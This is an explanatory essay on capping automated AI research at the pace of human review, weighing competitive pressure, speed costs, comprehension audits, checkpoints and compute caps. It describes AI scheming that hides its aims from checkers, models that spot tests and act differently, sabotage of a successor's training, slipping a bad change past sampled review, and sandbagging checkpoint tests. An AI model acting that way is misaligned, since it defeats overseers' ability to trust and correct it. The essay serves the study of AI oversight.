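# Competitive pressure against limiting AI progress to the speed of human review

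## What it means to hold AI to the speed of human review

AI systems now do much of the work of building newer AI systems, and they produce it faster than people can read it. One response would be a review limit, a rule that AI-driven research or decisions may go no faster than people can check and understand them. The main objection is that a company or country that accepts such a rule will fall behind those that refuse, so nobody will keep to it for long.

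The argument is mostly about frontier companies, the handful of firms that develop the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three aim at automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can be slight, with an AI suggesting hypotheses to a human researcher, or complete, with teams of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) carrying out every stage. The companies are now somewhere in between. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI writes most of their new code, but people still set the broad direction and make the major decisions, such as whether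 to release a model.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) models its simplest version as dC/dt = kC, where C is the research ability of AI systems. If the rate of improvement is proportional to that ability, C grows exponentially. The equation leaves out shortages of chips, data and new ideas, any of which could slow the growth. Under a review limit, progress could go no faster than the rate R at which people can check it. Once AI systems could improve faster than R, growth would become linear unless R rose too. No company has closed the loop completely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes full recursive self-improvement as not yet here and not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most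 institutions are ready for.

### Why an AI's approval may not be enough

In March 2024, scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing and called for "red lines" that AI developers should never cross. The organisers announced the meeting in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). One red line in the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

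What counts as approval is less clear, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out. A draft from the AI Futures Project, *Types of handoff to AIs*, describes a programmer who states a goal and then presses "tab" to accept whatever the AI suggests, unless it is obviously insane. This process technically has a human in the loop. Anthropic says that AI "leads" about a quarter of its research and development work, meaning that the AI does most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that a person can do all of that without understanding the result, and calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". For this reason, the definition of a review limit includes "understand" as well as "check".

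AI reviewers are faster than people and never tire, but the usual reason for keeping a human reviewer is that an AI might be scheming. Scheming means pursuing aims of its own while hiding this from the people who check it. Suppose one AI writes a change to a training process and a second AI approves it. If the second might be scheming, its approval is little evidence that the change is safe. A third AI could review the second, but the same doubt applies to the third, especially if all of them are copies of one model. The chain has to end in a checker that people have independent grounds to trust. Lermen points out that automated oversight is circular because it relies on a reliable, aligned overseer, and building one is itself a goal of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

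Tests do not yet provide those grounds. Models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Lermen cites a measurement on Anthropic's Mythos model in which probes of its internal workings found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily scheming, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence than it seems.

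The stakes are higher in AI research than in most other work because a misaligned agent could undermine its successor's training or the tests that would expose the successor's faults. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says developers face a bad choice between giving up their best tools because they can't trust them and using them at the risk of sabotage they may never notice.

All this counts against relying on an AI's approval alone, but AI reviewers can still be useful. When Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over its past code changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, all of which its engineers had let through. Human review also has a weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-made safety assessments could be badly misleading even if no AI is scheming, because alignment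 research is full of tasks that lack clear standards and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If that is right, slowing down to give human reviewers more time will still leave some of their mistakes uncorrected.

A simpler case for a limit applies to decisions outside research and does not assume that AI systems scheme. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to driving, where perfect brakes do not help if the driver has no time to react. Considered choices take time, so the faster events move, the less control people have over them, even when every machine works as intended.

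### How a review limit differs from a pause, a cap or a test

Under a review limit, AI research may go only as fast as people can check it, so the permitted speed is not fixed in advance. If better tools let reviewers work twice as fast with the same understanding, the research may go twice as fast too.

A pause completely stops some kind of AI development for a time. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A review limit lets work continue every day, as long as people keep up with it, and has no end date.

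A cap on computing power restricts only one input to AI progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists three main inputs (computing power, algorithms and data) and argues that a lasting halt would have to address them all, since advances in one can offset restrictions on another. AI agents working under a cap could still find better algorithms faster than anyone could follow. Under a review limit, a company could use as much computing power as it liked, provided people had checked and understood the work.

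A test before release comes late, because companies use their strongest models internally first. By the time the test begins, a model may already have helped build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. Unlike a review limit, a release test also applies to the finished model rather than to the work of making it.

Two recent proposals come closer to a review limit. The first, "pacing", means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a version that takes effect only once automated research crosses a risk threshold. Incentives would then move computing power and staff towards safety work or new applications of existing AI. The second,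 Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A", set out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would prohibit rapid AI-driven jumps in capability so that progress stays closer to its historical pace and reaches superintelligence around 2040. A review limit could be slower or faster than that, depending on how good people become at checking.

### The oversight gap

A review limit is meant to prevent what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people achieve. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. They distinguish both the gap and oversight itself from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, labour and tools available for checking, because a company can have plenty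 of capacity and not use it, whether because it decides that review costs too much or because it neglects it.

Automation could help human review keep up with AI progress. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review, although they may use that time to make models more capable, which creates more to review. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that human colleagues do not, and monitoring a program around the clock raises fewer objections than monitoring a person. AI may also provide better checking tools, or come to make fewer mistakes than people do.

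There are more ways it could widen the gap. Results may rest on mathematics that few people can follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. A few people could end up controlling dangerous decisions with little outside check. AI agents may make more errors than people because their abilities are limited, outsiders have tampered with them, or they game their targets. Time pressure makes reviewers careless. If each new model brings a larger jump in ability, each mistake also matters more.

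AI agents can also write far more than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one. That number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic reported about 30,000 at work at any one time in August 2026. The estimate overstates the review needed, because people don't check a colleague's work by reading every thought behind it. But even if only one token in a hundred mattered, there would be a hundred times more text than those researchers could read.

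There is some direct evidence that human reviewers are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in public AI projects and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Yet the share of changes that got at least one human review stayed at around 80% for those with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of it. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, and public projects differ from the private work of frontier companies. Still, the figures are consistent with people continuing to approve changes but looking at them less closely.

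A company's AI agents might produce 500 changes a day when its staff can properly read only 100.

The company can let unread changes queue, but the backlog then grows by 400 a day. After five days it holds 2,000 changes, which would take twenty days to read. So before long the company has to slow its agents to 100 changes a day, a fifth of what they could produce.

An AI developer whose agents make 500 changes a day can check a random sample of 100 and accept the rest. The agents keep working at full speed, but each flawed change has an 80% chance of being accepted unread. Sampling helps the developer estimate how often changes are flawed. If one change in twenty is flawed, a day's sample will contain about five of them. But sampling is a poor defence against a scheming AI that needs to get only one change through.

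Or it can approve the work unread, which keeps the signature and drops the check.

Only the queue is a strict review limit. Many companies would prefer a compromise in which an AI reads everything first and passes the most suspicious items to people. Anthropic does something like this with the records of its agents' activity. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 after further automated filtering. People still see only a sample, and its value depends on the AI that picked it. The company in the example could also raise its review capacity above 100 by hiring reviewers or having its agents write simpler changes, and the agents could then speed up without exceeding a strict limit.

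### The competitive objection

The competitive objection to slowing AI is older than the present speed of AI research. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed it among the standard reasons for dismissing a slowdown, arguing that careful developers would slow down and reckless ones would get there first. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023) raised a similar worry about decisions, since companies run by AI might operate much faster than companies run by people. The same objection can be made to limiting AI progress to the speed of human review.

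1. Checking by people is much slower than AI work.
2. A binding review limit therefore costs much speed.
3. Whoever accepts the limit alone loses ground that matters.
4. Rivals cannot be relied on to accept it together.
5. So the limit will not last, or it will cost more than it saves.

Frontier companies' own statements support the argument. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It also says that a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Under a joint pause, it says, the incentive to defect quietly, by going faster than the agreed limit while others keep to it, would be "enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects that avoiding deference to AIs will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as they grow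 more capable. It adds that deference goes well only if those AIs are not scheming, and that buying more time for safety work would be much better than deferring in a rush.

Each premise can be disputed. Human checking need not stay slow if AI tools can speed it up. Weston and Foerster (2025) deny that human involvement slows progress. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argues that people and AI systems doing research together would reach superintelligence both faster and more safely. How much a limit would slow progress also depends on how much automation would otherwise accelerate research. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a split on this question between observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

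Grace questions whether a lead in AI is worth having if the AI destroys its makers. She also doubts that restraint requires a world government. She gives the example of human cloning, a valuable technology that countries have barely pursued, without any explicit agreement as far as she knows. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

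Whether a limit would do more harm than good depends on how likely a disaster is without one and on what people lose by waiting. The AI Futures Project draft predicts that powerful actors will make mistakes in both directions, trusting AI systems while the danger is still high and keeping a human in the loop on decisions long after people mostly get in the way.

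## How much speed a review limit gives up

Two premises of the competitive objection are that people check much more slowly than AI systems work, and that a binding review limit therefore slows research a lot. The evidence for the first is strong. The second is less certain, because checking isn't the only thing that holds research back. A company that drops review gains little speed if its researchers then spend their days waiting for experiments to finish.

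### Output has outrun checking

By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Line counts are still a fair measure of review work, because somebody has to read the padded lines as well as the useful ones, so eight times the code per engineer means roughly eight times the reading.

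Some people at frontier companies have stopped trying to read all the code their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one produced. He thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

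The fall in review comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues found in public AI projects is consistent with this. They covered 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Over that time, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of their earlier level. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as they did in early 2024, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough, since the first figure is a median across contributors and the second pools all the changes that people reviewed. The result is what one would expect if the supply of human attention had hardly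 grown.

Review was least common for the most automated accounts. The study looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024, though the figure was nearer 40% in projects that were active throughout. The study picked the accounts by volume, not by evidence of AI use, so some may run older kinds of automation.

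### How much faster research has become

Producing more code does not speed up AI progress by the same proportion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

The best outside estimate of overall progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

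METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or near 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

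Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters here because how much speed a review limit gives up depends heavily on what else would slow a company down if it stopped reviewing.

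Even so, METR's estimate gives a rough upper bound on how much speed a limit would give up today. People wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code for much of METR's baseline period, and the company progressed at the baseline pace. If it went back to having people read everything, it should not fall far below that pace, so it would lose at most about half its current speed. The loss could be somewhat larger because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, or a good deal smaller because AI could still help with everything except the review itself.

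The ceiling is rising, however. METR also tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, which is an eightfold rise in a year, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. An agent can therefore hand its reviewer ever larger pieces of work, but the reviewer reads no faster than before.

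### What a developer gains by dropping review

A simple model shows how the cost depends on other delays. Suppose that, before AI, a research project took one unit of time. People spent a share h of it on review, a share c waiting for experiments, and the remaining 1 − h − c on everything else, such as thinking up ideas and writing code. AI then makes everything else s times faster but changes neither the review nor the waiting. With review, the project takes

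h + c + (1 − h − c)/s

and without review it takes

c + (1 − h − c)/s.

Dividing the longer time by the shorter gives the factor by which a developer speeds up when it drops review:

1 + h / (c + (1 − h − c)/s).

If review took a tenth of a developer's time before AI (h = 0.1), skipping it would have made the developer only about 11% faster. Suppose AI now does everything else 20 times faster and no time is spent waiting for experiments. The other work shrinks from 0.9 to 0.045 of the original total time, so review takes more than twice as long as all the rest. Dropping review then makes the developer about 3.2 times as fast. But if a fifth of the original time was spent waiting for experiments (c = 0.2), which AI doesn't shorten, dropping review makes the developer only about 1.4 times as fast.

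| Speed-up of other work (s) | No waiting (c = 0) | Some waiting (c = 0.05) | More waiting (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.0 | 1.5 |

As s grows, the factor tends to 1 + h/c. With c = 0.2, it can't exceed 1.5, however good the AI gets. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole.

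With s = 20, the work a developer finishes in one year after dropping review takes a rival that keeps review about 17 months if c = 0.2, and more than three years if c = 0. With c = 0.2, the rival still works about three times as fast as it did before AI.

The values of h and c are illustrative, not measured, and the model makes two assumptions that exaggerate what a developer gains by dropping review. First, it assumes that people never review one project while another project's experiment is running. If they can, they can do much of the review in time they would have spent waiting, so the limit slows them less. Second, it treats unchecked work as being as good as checked work, when in practice an undetected bug can ruin weeks of later experiments.

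Other assumptions understate how much speed a review limit gives up. AI-written code may take longer to review than the human code it replaces. If it took twice as long, the factor with s = 20 and c = 0.2 would rise from about 1.4 to 1.9. The model also leaves out a feedback loop. A developer that goes faster gets better AI sooner, which raises its s, so its lead could widen over time.

The formula also assumes that research needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, and there is some evidence against that. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the output of both research and code, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Either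 researchers can make progress with more code and relatively less of everything else, or much of the new code is worth little. Using models that allow some substitution, Kwa estimates that coding agents multiply researchers' productivity by between 2.3 and 2.9, though the figure could be around 2 if the code is padded. He notes that others at METR disagree.

A strict review limit takes away some of this flexibility because it requires people to check every change, even those they would otherwise skip. A company could still favour projects that need little reading. Waiting is probably easier to avoid, since researchers who think harder about each experiment may need fewer of them. That would weaken the cap of 1 + h/c.

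Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this kind of trade-off. The overall speed of research is roughly the speed of researchers to the power 0.55, times computing power to the power 0.45. If dropping review makes researchers 3.2 times as fast and computing power stays the same, overall research becomes about 1.9 times as fast. That falls between the two answers for s = 20 above and may be more realistic than either.

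### The dispute over how far research will accelerate

The factors in the table range from 1.1 to more than 12. A company's factor depends mostly on how fast AI can do the other work and how much waiting remains, and people who study automated AI research disagree about both.

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the case for a very large acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research but the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. Recursive self-improvement would speed up progress, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast research effort had to grow to keep it improving. They found that software had probably grown faster. In their model, this means that progress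 keeps accelerating until something else stops it. The two main obstacles they see are limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They think more efficient algorithms could overcome both.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a similar but more guarded view. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses a quantity, r, that compares the growth of automated research labour with diminishing returns. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

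The paper acknowledges that "no other bottleneck" is a big assumption, and it finds the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they have to. Training runs can also take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers can shorten them.

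Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must already be far faster than the overall figures suggest. Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, alongside more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up about tenfold, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

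If she is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Other constraints already cancel out much of the benefit of faster researchers, and they would also cancel out much of the benefit of freeing those researchers from review.

Sceptics doubt that AI systems do real research as well as benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running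 of trained models.

Forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, compared with METR's estimate of about two. These findings are compatible because agents may manage much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks, yet large numbers of them may still speed a company up more than forecasters expected.

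Someone who expects shortages of computing power to keep automated research slow should also expect a review limit to give up fairly little speed, because those shortages would also slow a developer that has no such limit. The limit gives up a lot of speed only if AI can do nearly all the work quickly and little else slows the research. Those are also the conditions for an intelligence explosion, which a limit is largely meant to prevent.

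### Ways to make review faster

A company can lose less speed to a review limit by making the review itself faster, most simply by hiring more reviewers. If five times as many people share the reading without getting in each other's way, h falls from 0.1 to 0.02. With s = 20, the speed gain from dropping review then falls from a factor of 3.2 to 1.4 if there is no waiting, and from 1.4 to 1.1 if c = 0.2.

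The cost of human reviewers shouldn't be the obstacle. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. A reviewer paid $1 million a year would cost about $4,000 per working day.

Finding people who can do the job is harder. Five readers who each understand a fifth of a change may miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together. Using AI may also erode the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who did not. If the amount of AI work keeps growing several-fold a year, hiring more reviewers can only postpone the problem.

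Reviewing a sample of one change in five also cuts h to 0.02 with no new staff, though it falls short of a strict limit. Sampling works well against common faults. If 5% of changes are faulty, checking 90 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty change. If only one in a thousand is faulty, the same assurance takes about 4,600 checks, so sampling protects poorly against a rare act of sabotage.

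AI help with review could save the most time, provided the AI is good at reviewing and people have reason to trust it. The evidence on AI's ability is mixed. AI systems do well when a computer can test the answer. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for ways to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

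Judging the quality of research is a different skill, and models are weaker at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement without an answer key, though neither is the same as reviewing a colleague's experiment.

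Anthropic has some evidence that AI models' research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, chosen because the person had made a good decision, the models won only about 20% of the time. So a model might give a useful second opinion when a researcher has gone astray but still be a poor replacement for a researcher who is making good decisions. The judge was also an AI, so the result is weaker evidence for anyone who doubts that AI systems can review each other.

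For now, AI can most plausibly take over the mechanical side of review, such as looking for bugs and rerunning analyses. People would still have to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, which would take as long as before. If the mechanical side were half the work and AI did it 20 times faster, dropping the remaining review would make a developer about 2.2 times as fast with no waiting, compared with 3.2 times if people had been doing all the review. With c = 0.2, it would make the developer 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.4.

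## Ways to write the limit down

Companies can hold each other to a review limit only if outsiders can tell when someone has broken it. Outsiders can't check a rule such as "no faster than people can understand", because nobody can observe understanding directly. People who draft rules therefore measure a substitute, such as a signature, an exam result, a model's test scores, a share of computing power or a number of days. A company under pressure can then comply with the rule even if people don't understand its work.

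### Approval rules

The 2024 Beijing red line on self-improvement is defined by whether a person gave approval. It binds no company, so a company that crosses it faces no penalty. A company could also satisfy it with very little effort, for example by having one employee approve a year of automated research in advance.

Some approval already works a little like that. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted in July 2026. He put Anthropic on the third step, where development is automatic and people step in only for exceptions, and said it was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Somebody at such a company has approved the arrangement without anyone approving most of the changes.

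Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the article leaves the extent of that understanding vague. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and the Act backs its duties with fines. But Article 14 governs how a system is designed, so a company could comply by providing clear manuals and displays that the overseers never look at.

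A regulator could test whether a company's reviewers catch problems before they approve work. Chan and colleagues suggest directing an AI to sabotage an experiment to see whether the company's normal checks catch it. A rule could set a pass mark for such tests, but the company would still know better than the regulator which kinds of sabotage its checks catch well.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for the research in a "comprehension audit", which they compare to a thesis defence. Regulators already certify what nuclear reactor operators know, although the principles behind reactors are much better understood than those behind AI models.

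The process has six stages. First, auditors spend long enough at the company to learn its systems. Second, they follow its work through code changes, experiments and planned releases. Third, they choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, and it may include hundreds of agent runs. Fourth, they hold the audit itself, a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Fifth, the company fixes the problems they found or appeals the findings. Sixth, the auditors look for trends across all their audits and adjust their standards.

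In the meeting, contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, including why they made each important decision. Good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results is enough. They don't have to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer each question.

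The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less critical area. It fails if it lacks understanding of something important. If a team fails, its contributors stop development, and the company must hold back every system that depends on their work, including systems for internal use, until they close the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Stalling doesn't help, because a contribution goes on hold if its team misses the deadline for the meeting.

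Of all the designs, this one tracks human understanding most closely. It is still a sample, though, so how much it catches depends on the number of audits. Suppose a fraction f of contributions would fail. One random audit misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

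If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of finding none is 0.75^17, or about 0.75%. If only 5% would fail, as with faulty code changes, it takes 90 audits to have a better than 99% chance.

These figures assume that every team that should fail an audit does. If half of them passed by cramming, a true failure rate of 25% would appear as 12.5%, and auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17. Even a clean record over 17 audits doesn't rule out a lower failure rate, since a company where 16% of contributions would fail has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

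Random audits can find some failures without stopping the rest. Suppose a company produces 400 contributions in a quarter and its staff don't properly understand 100 of them. Seventeen random audits will catch about four of those, and the other 96 or so will go ahead. So the audits would have to work mainly by deterrence. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

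The meetings would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two outside auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in all, and take the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting set-up. The larger burden is keeping staff familiar enough with the work to face an exam at short notice, which is the slowdown that a review limit is meant to cause.

No frontier company has yet tried these audits. A company under competitive pressure could try to pass them by employing a few people mainly to study what the agents produce and explain it to auditors. The rules partly guard against this, since auditors look for evidence that the understanding existed when the team approved the work, and they can insist on questioning the people who played a material part in it. But the auditors may depend on the company for money or access, and there are only a handful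 of frontier companies to audit. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a legal mandate under which the company can't choose its own auditor.

The exemption for model internals worries me less as a loophole than as a limit on what any exam can find.

 A team could explain every step of its training process perfectly and still have no idea whether the resulting model is scheming.

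### Capability checkpoints

A capability checkpoint is a set level of AI ability at which development must meet stated conditions before it continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing the industry in September 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues list capability checkpoints among his proposed measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of "unchecked" progress.

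In November, Amodei went further and made pacing one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), this would mean capability thresholds that block a model's training or deployment unless its safety and security have improved to match.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an earlier, similar idea, in which developers pause when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. Its versions ranged from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal requirement to pause.

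Checkpoints can limit speed even if AI research becomes extremely fast. METR's time horizon now doubles about every four months. Suppose a company must clear a checkpoint at each doubling, which takes two months, and makes no progress in the meantime. Each doubling would then take about six months. If automation cut the research time per doubling to two weeks, each doubling would still take two and a half months. However fast the research got, the company could not achieve more than one doubling every two months.

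Whether this amounts to a review limit depends on what the company must do to clear a checkpoint. If it only has to wait two months, reviewers may not have caught up by then. If outside evaluators must confirm that people understand the new model and how the company made it, development can go only as fast as the checking. Passing a checkpoint based only on the model's test results is little evidence that people understand the model, since a company could pass with a well-behaved model that nobody there can explain.

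Companies could also train a model to do badly on the tests that define a checkpoint. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to underperform. A company could also stay within the rules by stopping just short of a checkpoint and running many more copies of the model it already has.

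### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In its announcement, the group called the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. A month later, it set out rules that the United States could adopt on its own, and said its recommendations for an international deal were broadly similar.

One proposal limits how much computing power goes to making models more capable. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities. Auditors with deep access to the company would check these percentages, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast models were improving.

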